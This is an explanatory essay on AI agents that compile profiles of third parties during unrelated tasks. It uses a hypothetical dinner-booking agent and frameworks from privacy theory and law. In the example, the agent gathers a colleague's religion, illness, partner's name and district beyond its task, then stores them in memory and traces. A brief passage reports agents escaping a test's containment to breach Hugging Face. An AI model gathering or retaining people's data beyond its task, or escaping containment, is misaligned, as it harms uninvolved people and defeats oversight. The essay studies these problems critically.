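# AI agents that compile profiles of people as a side effect of unrelated tasks

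## What it means to profile someone in passing

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as web search, a browser, email or a folder of files. It is built around a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which reads text and produces more text. Companies sell agents as assistants for everyday chores. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Minding Mindful Machines* (2025), an early overview of what agents mean for data protection, gives restaurant reservations as a typical example.

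The tasks given to AI agents often involve reading about people. An agent's user is the person or organisation it works for. The data subject is the person a piece of information is about, who is often not the user. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, quotes the privacy researcher Veronica Rivera on the simplest case, in which an agent that reads its user's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, even if they never agreed to it.

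An agent builds an incidental profile when it picks up facts about one person from several places, although its task did not call for them. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, lists related risks of more capable agents. They may seek out new personal information without the person's knowledge, and they may use or infer sensitive information for a goal that did not obviously involve any.

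### How an agent works

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as large language models (LLMs) "autonomously using tools in a loop". The loop is the part that matters for privacy. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this loop works in Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent.

The program around the model combines the user's request with instructions and a list of available tools, and sends this text, called the prompt, to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to run a command. If it requests a tool, the program carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a final answer. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

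The working context is the text the model can see at any moment, and by default it only grows. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so whatever a tool returned at the second step is still there at the fortieth. Earlier messages and tool calls also stay when the user writes again. The model's own reasoning accumulates there too, as He (2026) points out in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*. Tools seldom return only the fact requested, so unless something trims the result, a search for a phone number also adds the surrounding page.

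### A dinner for Judith

In a hypothetical case, Owen works in a company's Bristol office, and Judith, a colleague from the Utrecht office, is visiting on Thursday. Owen asks his AI agent, which has access to his calendar, his mail and the web, to book dinner for four at a restaurant that suits her diet.

The assistant finds the free evening in the calendar and searches Owen's mail for any mention of what Judith eats. It finds only her full name and job title, in her signature. So it searches the web for her name, her employer and the word "vegetarian". The top result is the newsletter of a Seventh-day Adventist congregation in Utrecht, whose editors thank Judith, a member, for running the vegetarian lunches. This looks promising because many Adventists eat no meat.

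The assistant searches again, this time for food allergies, and finds a fundraising page on which Judith writes that she has coeliac disease and will run ten kilometres for a patients' charity with her partner, Pieter. To check that this is the same Judith, the assistant opens a neighbourhood paper's report on the run, where a caption gives her employer and the district where she lives. The employer matches. The assistant books a restaurant with vegetarian and gluten-free dishes and sends Owen two lines with the time and address. It also saves a note about Judith so it won't have to search again the next time she visits.

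Owen wanted to know where Judith could eat. While looking into this, his assistant learned her religion, a health condition, her partner's name and the part of town where she lives.

### Where the facts remain

Personal data from a job like this can stay in four places: the working context, the trace, the persistent memory and the output.

The working context lasts as long as the conversation does, though not always in full. Models can take in only so much text at once, and they get worse at finding things in it as it grows, so developers prune it. Anthropic recommends clearing old tool results as one of the safest ways to do this. Another method is compaction, which replaces the long history with a summary. Compaction might remove the congregation's newsletter but keep the words "Adventist, coeliac". In Codex, according to Bolin, the replacement includes an encrypted item that preserves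 the model's understanding of the conversation, and Owen couldn't open it to check for Judith's name. Developers prune to reduce cost and improve performance, so any benefit to Judith's privacy is incidental.

The trace is the stored record of the agent's steps, including its tool calls and their results. Developers keep traces to find out what went wrong, and auditors can use them to hold somebody to account. Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, calls such logs a "shadow memory" in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) and warns that they may hold data on third parties unrelated to the purpose of the work.

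Default settings tend to keep a lot of data. Sentry's *Data Privacy*, a page for customers of its software-monitoring service, lists what the service's agent integrations collect unless the customer turns this off: prompts, model responses, and the arguments and results of tool calls. In the GitHub code for OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the setting that includes the inputs and outputs of tool calls in traces was on by default. Contracts can limit what is kept. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an arrangement under which the company keeps neither the prompts nor the model responses of eligible customers once it has processed a request. That arrangement doesn't cover the separate copy a developer creates by sending traces to a monitoring service.

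Persistent memory consists of the notes an agent keeps from one task to the next, and these notes can allow a profile to keep growing. Anthropic offers developers a memory tool that lets Claude create, read, update and delete files outside the working context. The note about Judith would be one of these files. According to the AEPD, an agent's memory can hold enough detail about people, including third parties, to infer profiles of them. Users of OpenAI's "dots", a line of always-on assistants, can turn off memory sharing with ChatGPT, but Grantham-Philips reports that this does not automatically delete what the agent has already received.

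Because an agent acts on the world through its tools, its output includes the booking form and any email it sends, as well as the message to Owen. Search queries count too. The AEPD in effect describes calls to internet tools as partial outputs, which the user may never notice. The assistant sent a search engine a query that combined Judith's name, her employer and food allergies, but Owen saw only a two-line message. Anyone who checked only that message would find no problem. In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of research on agents and privacy, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) observe that a more autonomous agent retrieves more than it returns.

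### When a collection counts as an incidental profile

A collection of facts is an incidental profile if it concerns an identifiable person, comes from several sources, and includes facts not requested in the task, and if the agent or whoever runs it keeps or uses those facts.

Judith is clearly identifiable, since the assistant had her full name from the start and confirmed that it had the right woman. Even if the fundraising page had belonged to a different Judith, the assistant would still hold a profile of Owen's colleague, but the profile would wrongly list an illness.

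The four facts about Judith came from a newsletter, a fundraising page and a local paper. If she had instead put them all on her own homepage and the assistant had read them there, she would have combined them herself, for readers she had in mind. A single source can still reveal a lot. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that can infer something about its user's eyesight because the user often has it read messages aloud.

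*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that inference is a reason to rethink what counts as sensitive data, since it can produce sensitive information that nobody disclosed. The point is fair, but an inference from one source is not yet a compilation. Lahjouji and Colaco draw a similar distinction for leaks, which they call inference when a single response reveals the hidden fact and composition when it takes two or more.

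It is harder to decide whether the task required a fact. Pieter's name and the district are unnecessary however the task is read. The religion and the disease are closer calls, because both are evidence about what Judith can eat. Still, the restaurant and Owen only need to know "no meat, no gluten", not the reason. *Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents react to missing web pages and similar errors, classifies "scraped data disclosure" as scope overreach, its category for agents that go beyond the task's intended search space. An agent can do this without encountering an error. The AEPD notes that a badly prepared request for information can be enough to bring in personal data irrelevant to the purpose.

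The last condition is that the agent keeps or uses the facts. The saved note meets this condition for Judith, and the trace alone would too. Without either, the answer depends on what counts as use. The loop feeds the whole working context to the model at every step, so if that counted, an agent would use everything it had ever read and the condition would exclude nothing. A better test is whether a fact affects a query, a choice or a message. Judith's religion helped determine the choice of restaurant, but Pieter's name affected nothing and counts only because the note and the trace preserve it. An assistant that read the same pages and discarded everything after the booking would be a borderline case, since its profile would have existed for only a few minutes.

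### What it is not

If Owen had typed "find out everything you can about Judith", the profile would have been the task. Developers can defend against some requests of that kind. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to decline when someone asks for private information about real people, such as their addresses. This defence doesn't cover a request to book dinner, which gives the model no reason to decline.

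Leaking the user's own data is another kind of failure. Grantham-Philips reports an example from the autumn of 2026. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a pickup and gave Robb's home address to the buyer, who turned up late at night. Robb had stored the address in his seller's profile and had granted the agent "always allow" permissions without understanding how much they covered. The only problem was that the agent disclosed a fact it already had about its user, whereas in Judith's case something has gone wrong before anyone discloses anything.

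Language models can also reproduce personal data memorised in training, which was the main privacy worry when they only answered questions. An agent, by contrast, looks up information during its task, so its findings are stored in notes and logs. According to *Beyond Disclosure* (2026), people can picture a memory feature, but not a model's parameters, as a place where they can view and delete data.

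In a data breach, someone gets past a barrier. *Beyond Disclosure* recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped the containment of an internal cybersecurity test, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models. Owen's assistant got past no barrier, because it read his mail with his permission and opened public web pages. A later breach could expose the trace, which would be a second problem for Judith.

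Requests for biographies are harder to classify. A conference organiser might ask an agent for a list of twelve speakers with short biographies. The agent gathers facts about identifiable people from many sources and keeps them, but the organiser asked for this, so a list limited to the posts, books and prizes that conference programmes usually print is not an incidental profile. If the agent adds a speaker's divorce, which it found in an old interview, it has gone beyond the request for that speaker. The agent might instead leave such details out of the list but keep the interview, the speaker's home address and the names of two children in its trace. By the definition above, this speaker has an incidental profile, even though the organiser can't tell from the list. That seems right, although it makes such profiles much more common than agents' answers would suggest.

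The AEPD, discussing an agent that arranges an employee's business trip, advises starting from a human office assistant who does the same work with the same data. Most people would find it odd if a human assistant, sent to book a table in place of Owen's agent, came back with a file on Judith. The problem may be a breach of contextual integrity, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains as the movement of information from a context where it was appropriate into one where it is not. But it would be hard to say when the assistant should have stopped, because every fact about Judith was accessible to anyone who looked and each step looked useful for booking the dinner, even though nobody wanted the resulting file.

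## Contextual integrity and appropriate flows of information

Any complaint Judith has concerns facts that anyone could have looked up. In *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of privacy in public. Most privacy theories at the time focused on protecting people from the state or protecting their intimate lives, and they gave little basis for protecting details collected from shops, streets and public registers.

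One of Nissenbaum's cases was Lotus Marketplace: Households, a database that a software company and a credit bureau announced in 1990. It would have listed the addresses, incomes and buying habits of about 120 million Americans. The companies dropped the plan after some 30,000 letters of protest, but their executives still insisted that it would not have violated anyone's privacy, because the information was in the public domain and none of it was sensitive.

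Nissenbaum calls this defence the "knock-down" argument. Someone who walks through town in a red sweater has shown it to everybody and can't expect people to look away or keep quiet about it. Demanding that would restrict other people's freedom over a trivial fact. She replies that the argument is vague about what the person agreed to. Shoppers who accept that others can see into their carts haven't thereby agreed to let a company record the contents, combine them with other records and sell the result. Copyright law already separates showing something from giving up control over it, so the distinction is workable.

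According to Nissenbaum, people resent information leaving the setting in which they gave it. She borrows an example from the philosopher Ferdinand Schoeman, of a woman who is active in the gay pride movement in San Francisco but says nothing about it to her family and coworkers in Sacramento. The streets of San Francisco are public, but the woman hasn't given up her privacy in Sacramento. Each setting has norms about what information fits it, and Nissenbaum uses the term "contextual integrity" to mean that information moves according to those norms.

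*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) made contextual integrity a benchmark for judging surveillance. Drawing on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's "spheres of justice", Nissenbaum required that information suit its context and be distributed according to that context's rules. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, give examples of such rules: people may volunteer information, owe it to someone or share it in confidence. In her book *Privacy in Context* (2010), Nissenbaum denied that privacy is a right to control personal information or to restrict access to it. She wrote that people care most that information flows appropriately.

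### The five parameters

In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes every flow of personal information by five parameters: the data subject, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which information passes from sender to recipient. Consent is a familiar example, but information also passes in confidence, by purchase, by legal duty, or under a warrant.

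A description of an information flow identifies people by role, because it matters that a recipient is a doctor and not just anyone. It must specify all five parameters, since changing any one can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. Street cameras, for instance, change the transmission principle, because people can't look back at whoever watches the recording as they could at a passer-by. Observation is then no longer reciprocal, even though, as defenders of the cameras point out, any passer-by could see what the camera sees.

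Entrenched norms are the expectations about such flows that people in a context already share, whether or not they are written into law. For example, coworkers don't ask each other about their salaries. A practice that breaks an entrenched norm is a prima facie violation of contextual integrity, meaning it is wrong unless something justifies it. To find out whether anything does, Nissenbaum compares who gains and who loses under the old and new practices, then how the practices affect moral and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and finally how well they serve the purposes of the context.

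Medical confidentiality illustrates the last of these. Patients who fear that their records will be shared may lie to their doctors or avoid them, which defeats the purpose of medicine for them and for anyone they infect. The same reasoning can support sharing information against a patient's wishes, as when a doctor reports a contagious disease to health authorities.

### The dinner, flow by flow

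Owen could have asked Judith what she eats. Judith would have been the sender, Owen the recipient, as a colleague arranging a meal, and her dietary needs the information. The transmission principle would have been that she answered knowing why he asked. Hardly anyone would object to that flow. Owen's assistant instead obtained the same information, along with much other information, through other flows.

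| Step | Sender | Recipient | Information about Judith | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading Owen's mail | Judith | Owen, then his assistant | Name and job title | She signs her messages to colleagues |
| Opening the newsletter | The congregation's editors | The assistant | Religion | A search for her name, without her knowledge |
| Opening the fundraising page | Judith | The assistant | Coeliac disease, partner's name | She wrote it to attract sponsors |
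| Opening the local paper | The paper | The assistant | Employer and district | A check that this was the same Judith |
| Searching the web | The assistant | A search company | Name, employer and a question about allergies | Whatever the search company's terms allow |
| Booking the table | The assistant | The restaurant | Dietary needs, if the form mentions them | The kitchen needs them to feed her |
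| Storing the trace | The agent's software | The developer or a monitoring service | All of the above | The software's settings |

The mail and the booking follow ordinary norms between colleagues and between hosts and restaurants, but the flow of information from the newsletter to Judith's workplace does not. The newsletter's editors thanked Judith, a volunteer, in front of her congregation, and would also have had in mind strangers looking for a church in Utrecht. When a search for her name brings the same sentence to her workplace, both the recipient and the transmission principle change. Nissenbaum's 1998 paper lists marital status and sexual orientation among the things an employer shouldn't expect employees to reveal, and religion plausibly belongs with them.

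The fundraising page is a harder case, because people often send such pages to their colleagues. Judith might have sent hers to Owen, who would then have learned of her illness appropriately, as a possible sponsor. The only difference is that his assistant read the page to plan a meal for her benefit, so the breach seems mild. The flow of her partner's name is harder to justify, because Pieter is also a data subject and has nothing to do with the dinner. The trace is probably the worst of these flows, because it can send all of this information to companies that have no part in the dinner.

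The breaches seem hard to justify. Judith has coeliac disease, so she has a serious interest in a safe meal, but she also has an interest in deciding who at work knows about her illness and her faith. It seems unfair for a colleague's software to hold such facts without her knowledge. The purposes of the other contexts also matter. Fundraising pages work because people tell personal stories on them, and runners would write less if they expected their colleagues' assistants to read the pages for other purposes. The search helped plan a dinner, but asking Judith one question would have worked just as well. The case for searching would be stronger if she were on a plane and the restaurant needed an answer within the hour, though even that would only justify finding out what she eats, not where she lives.

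This holds even if none of the facts were secret. Nissenbaum argues that ten people seeing the contents of a shopping cart on ten occasions is not equivalent, for privacy, to one party recording them all. Judith's congregation, sponsors and neighbours each knew some of the facts about her, but the assistant had all of them. Survey research gives this view some support. Nissenbaum reports from her work with Kirsten Martin that people have strong, systematic expectations even about facts in public records, such as whether someone voted in the last election.

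### Recipient, sender or conduit

The table treats the assistant as a recipient, which is open to dispute. Owen might see it as only a conduit, like a postal service carrying letters addressed to someone else. The recipient would then be Owen, who received only a time and an address. On that reading, Judith's religion reached nobody, so there is no flow to judge.

Software that chose a restaurant partly because of the newsletter and saved a note about it must count as a recipient. But the theory identifies recipients by role, and an AI agent has no settled role. The closest is that of a human office assistant, which Spain's data protection authority recommends as a starting point. A human assistant, however, would forget most of the newsletter within a week and wouldn't send a copy to a monitoring company. The software is also the sender of the query and the booking.

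Participants at the June 2026 symposium on contextual integrity thought that agents complicate the usual understanding of senders, receivers and permissions, according to *The 8th PrivaCI Symposium Report* (Sanfilippo and Shvartzshnaider, 2026). They were also suspicious of the word "agent", which can obscure who is acting and in whose interest, and can lead users to overestimate their own control while a company keeps it. For the dinner, this is a reason to count the companies that run the assistant as recipients wherever they can read what it read. Participants the previous year had already called for extending the theory to non-human agents, according to *The 7th PrivaCI report* (Engelmann and Shvartzshnaider, 2025). Neither report settles which role an agent should have, and the answer may well differ between flows.

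### Norms as rules over sequences of messages

Nissenbaum and three computer scientists turned part of the theory into logic in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, 2006). Their model can express many of the privacy notions in American laws on health records, financial data and children's use of the web. Because its norms are formulas, standard procedures can check, for example, whether a policy complies with a law.

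Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, describe how the model works and how they later extended it. It contains parties who hold roles, such as patient or doctor, and who send each other messages about people. A history of the system is a sequence that alternates between states and actions. (Logicians call this history a trace, but it is an abstract object and not the log that an AI agent's software stores.) Each state includes everyone's roles and everyone's knowledge. In the notation that Radics (2009), in *Privacy in Context*, uses to summarise the 2006 paper, the knowledge is a set *k* of triples, each stating that one party knows a certain attribute of another. When party *q* receives message *m*, the new set is

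k′ = k ∪ ({q} × content(m))

In words, *q* now knows everything in the message and everything *q* knew before. By this definition, Owen's assistant is a recipient because the newsletter added a triple to *k*.

A norm determines which histories of communication respect privacy. Norms can be positive, permitting messages, or negative, restricting them. Under American rules, for example, a hospital may disclose health information for treatment (a positive norm), but disclosing psychotherapy notes requires the patient's authorisation (a negative norm). A message is acceptable if it satisfies at least one applicable positive norm and every applicable negative norm.

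Datta and colleagues illustrate their notation with a rule for hospitals, and a similar rule can be written for dinners. In words: information about a person's health may pass to whoever is arranging her meal only if she provides it herself for the sake of the meal, or has agreed beforehand that someone else may provide it. In symbols:

```
∀ s, r, m, q, a, t :
   send(s, r, m, t) ∧ about(m, q, a) ∧ health(a) ∧ host(r, q, t)
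      → ( s = q ∧ purpose(m, meal) )
         ∨ ∃ t′ < t : consent(q, s, r, a, t′)
```

Here *s* is the sender, *r* the recipient, *m* the message, *q* the data subject, *a* the type of information and *t* the time. The first line covers every possible combination of these. The second limits the rule to messages that carry health information about a person to her host. The two ways to comply come after the arrow, and the last line requires consent at some earlier time *t′*. The 2006 paper used linear temporal logic, which doesn't need explicit times because it has operators for "at some earlier time" and "always". This kind of logic can also express future duties, such as a company's duty to notify the person later.

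Under the rule, a host's use of the fundraising page is a violation. Judith is both sender and subject, so *s* = *q* holds, but she wrote the page to raise money and never agreed to let a host use it. A real norm would need exceptions, because few people would mind if a colleague in Utrecht mentioned that Judith can't eat bread.

The result depends on the purpose of the page, and Datta and colleagues leave purposes to human judgement because a computer has no record of them. They also assume that senders tag each message with the types of information it contains. Hospitals might do this, but the congregation's editors did not tag their thanks for the lunches as information about religion. The researchers' audit program therefore checks the conditions it can and leaves the rest for a person to decide. They suggest that it could do the same before an action as well as after. For Owen's assistant,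 the remaining condition would be the purpose of Judith's page. A language model may be able to judge that purpose, which is one reason researchers now test models on contextual integrity.

### When the sum is worse than the parts

The dinner rule judges one message at a time, and critics can object that the whole theory does too. Suppose a colleague may properly see Judith's office calendar, the hotel booking for her visit and her running club's schedule. Together, these show where she will be alone on Tuesday evening, even though no single flow broke a norm. The formal model does include this combined information, as part of *k*. Because norms can refer to past messages, someone could write a rule against this particular combination, but only if they thought of it in advance.

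Nissenbaum was already aware of the problem in her 1998 paper, where she gave two reasons why people are offended when facts about them are compiled. One is that compiling almost always moves information out of its context, which is a point about single flows. The other is about the collected facts, which can expose a person even if the separate facts don't.

Nissenbaum gave a fuller answer in 2019 with the "data food chain", in which someone derives higher-order data from lower-order data. She retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest mentions at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him was a murderer. A man then greets the priest and says that he was the first person to confess to him. A guest who hears both remarks knows that the man is a murderer. In a more recent case, the retailer Target inferred from purchases which of its customers were pregnant. Companies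 that do this tend to argue that they were entitled to the data and therefore to what they inferred from it. Nissenbaum replies that the inference is its own type of information, with its own norms, and adds that nobody would defend a fertiliser bomb on the ground that its ingredients are harmless. If the norms let Facebook learn a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, Facebook violates them by inferring it from a list of friends.

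This answer works well for Judith's Tuesday evening, because her being alone at a certain place is a new fact with its own norms. It works less well when nobody has inferred anything. Owen's assistant ended up with a religion, an illness, a partner and a district, and drew no further conclusion from them. One could treat the file itself as a type of information, much as Nissenbaum treats "rural everlasting", a label that data brokers invented for older, poorer and less educated people in the countryside. But the five parameters don't help decide how many facts make a file or which norm forbids it. The legal scholar Daniel Solove counts aggregation as a harm in its own right, which may be more direct.

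Nissenbaum has considered additions to contextual integrity that would help. Anupam Datta urged her to include the use of information as another parameter, and by 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. With Datta and two other colleagues, she was also developing a notion of "origin" for cases in which the type of information no longer offers enough protection. This applies to an agent's memory. If a note reads "Adventist, coeliac", nothing in it shows that "Adventist" came from a church newsletter and "coeliac" from an appeal to sponsors, so an agent working on a later task cannot tell which norms came with each.

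### Custom, old and new

A theory that starts from entrenched norms may defend whatever people are used to. Nissenbaum partly accepts this objection. She gives existing norms the benefit of the doubt because she presumes they reflect a settled compromise among many interests, but she concedes that critical theorists may call this naive, since customs often survive because they suit the powerful. She argues that the three-part evaluation can expose bad customs as well as bad innovations. At the 2025 symposium, Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Kirsten Martin proposed going further by setting a minimum standard of human dignity that no local norm could override.

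For AI agents, the greater danger seems to be that their searches will become customary. If everyone's assistant looks up dinner guests, then in a few years people will expect it, and the flow from the newsletter to the office will conform to an entrenched norm. Nissenbaum recognised in 1998 that critics could say any surveillance becomes acceptable this way, and she answered that norms must protect something of value beyond convention. Yet the step-by-step procedure in Nissenbaum and Shvartzshnaider's *Privacy in Context / Interactive Glossary* ends as soon as a flow conforms to a norm, without reaching the evaluation stage. Anyone who applied it to agents in 2030 might find nothing to evaluate. Companies can also speed up this change in norms. At the 2026 symposium, Noah Apthorpe used the term "context gaming" for organisations shaping people's expectations until a questionable flow looks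 normal. He recommended combining contextual integrity with data minimisation, the rule against collecting more personal data than the purpose requires. That rule would apply to Judith's dinner even if people became used to such searches.

### Where no norm exists yet

Few people yet have settled expectations about what a colleague's AI agent may read. The glossary calls this gap a lacuna and treats it like a breach, so the analyst goes on to consider interests, values and the purposes of the context. Nissenbaum had earlier thought of this evaluation as a comparison between an old practice and a new one, but she came to think that it can proceed without an older practice.

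Contextual integrity still applies to agents, but it loses an advantage where no norm has been established. Much of its appeal is that people can usually recognise a broken norm without first agreeing on a moral theory. Without a norm, Owen and Judith may weigh a convenient dinner against an unwanted search quite differently. Comparing the agent to a human assistant helps somewhat, most for the reading and least for the trace, which has no close human equivalent.

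Kumar, Zimmer and Vitak (2024) observe in *A Roadmap for Applying the Contextual Integrity Framework in Qualitative Privacy Research* that studies of how people use computers mostly measure which flows people find appropriate and rarely evaluate those flows with the full framework. Yan Shvartzshnaider and Vasisht Duddu argue that research on language models often applies contextual integrity in name only. Skipping this evaluation matters more for agents than for older technology. A survey can show what people expect of doctors and banks, but respondents who have never thought about agents that read newsletters may be guessing, and a model trained to match their answers would learn those guesses.

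## Aggregation and what combining harmless facts adds

Contextual integrity can explain what is wrong when a church newsletter turns up at Judith's workplace, but it is harder to apply to a file whose every entry arrived by an acceptable route. Solove thought the word "privacy" was too vague to guide judges and lawmakers, so *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (Solove, 2005) replaces it with a list of activities that cause people problems. One of these is aggregation, which means gathering information about a person. Solove argued that a single detail tells a reader little, but many details together form a portrait that can reveal things the person never expected anyone to know. Open Rights Group's summary of the list, also titled *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, puts aggregation under the processing of information, separate from its collection and its spread, so a file can be a problem before anyone shares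 it.

Aggregation often occurs alongside identification, secondary use and disclosure, but can occur without them. Identification means linking information to a particular person, as Owen's assistant did when it checked that the runner with coeliac disease was the Judith from the Utrecht office. Secondary use means using information for a new purpose without the person's consent. It can involve a single fact, as when the assistant used an appeal to sponsors to plan a meal. Disclosure means revealing something true that affects a person's safety or how others judge them. Seton Hall Law School's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* gives the example of a government agency that reveals someone's address to a stalker. A colleague who already knew Judith well and copied facts about her into a private file would have aggregated them without identifying her or disclosing anything.

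Aggregation's inclusion in Solove's taxonomy doesn't explain why it is wrong in a given case. María Angel and Ryan Calo have criticised the taxonomy for giving up on the question of what distinguishes privacy from other concerns. Solove (2026) replies that privacy is a group of different things that resemble one another without all sharing any one feature. Even if he is right, someone who objects to a profile still has to say what it adds to the facts in it. A profile can identify a person, reveal a fact that no source states, or show how someone lives.

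### Identity, inference and a picture of a life

Identity is the easiest of these to measure. Take a town of 10,000 people, and suppose that birthdays are spread evenly over the year, ages evenly over 80 years, and that half the people are women. Someone who knows only a resident's sex has 5,000 candidates. The year of birth alone leaves 125, and the day and month alone leave about 27. Taken together, these facts allow

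365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400

combinations, so the expected number of people in each is 10,000 / 58,400, or about 0.17. Most combinations fit nobody. If a combination does fit one resident, the chance that it fits no other is

(1 − 1/58,400)^9,999 ≈ 0.84

In such a town, birth date and sex together single out about 84% of the residents, but town, birth date, or sex alone singles out far fewer.

The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney made the best-known estimate of this kind in 2000. Using the 1990 census, she calculated that birth date, sex and five-digit postal code were probably enough to single out 87% of people in the United States. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in 2006 and got about 63%. Both figures are now dated, and the result depends heavily on how many people share a postal code. By the formula above, birth date and sex single out about 65% of people in an area of 25,000, but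 18% in a city of 100,000.

Deleting Judith's name from the assistant's note would not protect her, by the same arithmetic. Suppose that 200 people work in the Utrecht office, that one person in 100 has coeliac disease, that one in 3,000 is an Adventist, and that the two are unrelated. The expected number of Adventists with coeliac disease in the office is 200 / 300,000, or about 0.0007, so a note that reads "Utrecht office, Adventist, coeliac" identifies Judith even without her name.

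Combined facts can also support a conclusion that appears in none of the sources. The local paper gives Judith's district, and Adventists hold services on Saturdays. Someone who found her house could guess that she is out on Saturday mornings. The guess may be wrong, in which case the file contains a false claim that nobody published.

Combining facts can give a picture of someone's life without revealing a new name or leading to a new conclusion. Someone who knows of Judith's faith, her illness, her partner and her charity run has a fair idea of what matters to her and which requests she would find hard to refuse. Of the things aggregation adds, this picture is the hardest to defend as an addition, because a sceptic can point out that it contains nothing that isn't in the list of facts.

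### From "each" to "all"

People who defend such files usually argue that if anyone may read each fact, anyone may keep all of them together. The following applies that argument to Judith's case.

1. The assistant may read the newsletter, the fundraising page and the local paper, each taken alone.
2. Whoever may do each of several things may do all of them.
3. Whoever may read something may keep it.
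4. A collection contains nothing beyond the facts in it, so nobody can object to the collection without objecting to one of the facts.
5. Therefore the assistant may keep all the facts together.

The first premise is doubtful for the newsletter, but suppose it is true. The second is false as a general rule. A guest at a party may take any slice of the cake but not every slice. Deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, reflects this. If P means "it is permitted that", then

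P(a) ∧ P(b) does not entail P(a ∧ b)

A defender can fairly answer that cake runs out and web pages don't, and that reading one newspaper rarely makes it wrong to read another. Perhaps permissions add up unless the combination does something new. The argument then depends on the fourth premise, which is false whenever the combination yields an identity or an inferred fact. In the town of 10,000, a list of everyone born on 3 May and a list of everyone born in 1961 are each nearly useless for finding one person, but together they can identify someone who appears on both.

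The third premise fails because letting others see something doesn't mean agreeing to let them record it, as Nissenbaum argued with the example of shopping carts.

Even if the assistant was allowed to open each page, it might not be allowed to hold the file, so someone has to consider the file as a whole. None of this proves that the assistant did wrong.

### Secret collections of unclassified records

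Computer scientists encountered the same faulty step when designing databases for armed forces and intelligence agencies. Each record has a label, such as "unclassified" or "secret", and each user has a clearance. The software compares the two when the user requests a record. The usual example of how this check fails is an intelligence agency's telephone directory. The switchboard is allowed to give a caller any one extension, but the complete directory is secret because it reveals how many people work in each department. Each request for a single entry passes the check, so a caller can obtain the whole directory by making enough requests.

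The designers called this the aggregation problem and distinguished it from the inference problem, in which a user deduces a secret from records that are not secret. If one unclassified table lists the engineers on a project and another lists their specialities, a reader may work out what the project is building. A fairly clear remedy is for the agency to classify the link between the tables. The directory is harder to protect. If the agency marks every entry secret, the switchboard can't do its job. If it limits each caller to 50 entries, two callers can pool their results. The software would at least have to record what each caller had already received, which is the idea behind history-based access rules, but it still couldn't account for what callers had learned elsewhere.

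Permissions for AI agents often work like the labels on those records. Owen allows his assistant to read his mail and search the web, and the software checks each request against those permissions. That check covers only the first premise of the argument above.

### The mosaic theory in American law

Governments have long known that harmless pieces of information can together reveal a secret. The legal scholar David Pozen calls "mosaic-making" a basic precept of intelligence gathering, in a passage quoted in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (Kerr, 2012). Orin Kerr, a law professor, gave the name "mosaic theory" to a similar idea about what the police may learn. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and judges traditionally decided whether a search had occurred by examining each step the police took separately. If no single step was a search,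 there had been no search. For example, watching a car on a public road was not a search, because anybody can see the car.

A federal appeals court considered this question in 2010, in the case of Antoine Jones, a suspected drug dealer whose car the police had tracked by GPS for 28 days. It held that the tracking was a search even though every journey took place in public. Judge Douglas Ginsburg reasoned that a stranger might see one journey but had essentially no chance of seeing them all. The full month also revealed things that no single trip could. An observer can conclude little from one visit to a gynaecologist, but more if a trip to a baby shop follows a few weeks later. In Ginsburg's words, no single journey shows the difference between "a day in the life and a way of life". This is the best answer to the objection that a profile adds nothing to the separate facts in it. Habits, and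 breaks in them, exist only across several days, so they aren't among those separate facts.

Ginsburg relied on a 1989 decision about criminal records, in which the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a person's "rap sheet" even though the convictions on it were public. The Court saw a vast difference between files scattered across courthouses and one computerised summary. (Part of that difference is the cost of finding the files.)

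When Jones's case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, but the majority opinion relied on their having physically attached a device to the car. Five justices also wrote or joined opinions closer to Ginsburg's. Samuel Alito, writing for four of them, asked whether people expect the police to follow a suspect so closely for so long. Sonia Sotomayor asked whether people expect the government to record and combine their movements so that it can learn their beliefs and sexual habits more or less at will. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their physical movements, and that the police conduct a search when they obtain seven days of a phone's location records.

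These decisions restrain only the government and those who act for it, so they don't apply to Owen's assistant. They matter here because judges had to decide whether a collection of individually permitted observations could itself require permission.

### How many pieces are too many

Kerr thinks courts should reject the mosaic theory, mainly because nobody can say when a mosaic is complete. If 28 days of tracking is too long, 14 days might be too, or even 3.6. A device that records for one hour a day over 28 days could count as 28 days of monitoring or as 28 hours. If the limit is seven days, and the police track someone for five days and then for three more some years later, Kerr asks whether the total is eight days or whether the first five no longer count. It is also unclear how to add six days of GPS to three days of phone records and a day of watching from a parked car, or whether state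 and federal investigations count together. A court would also have to decide whether a mosaic exists once the police have the pieces, or only when somebody combines or analyses them. Kerr adds that piecing together small facts used to be considered good police work.

With Owen's assistant, it is similarly hard to say whether a note with two facts about Judith would have been acceptable, or whether a fact in a forgotten log counts as much as one in the note.

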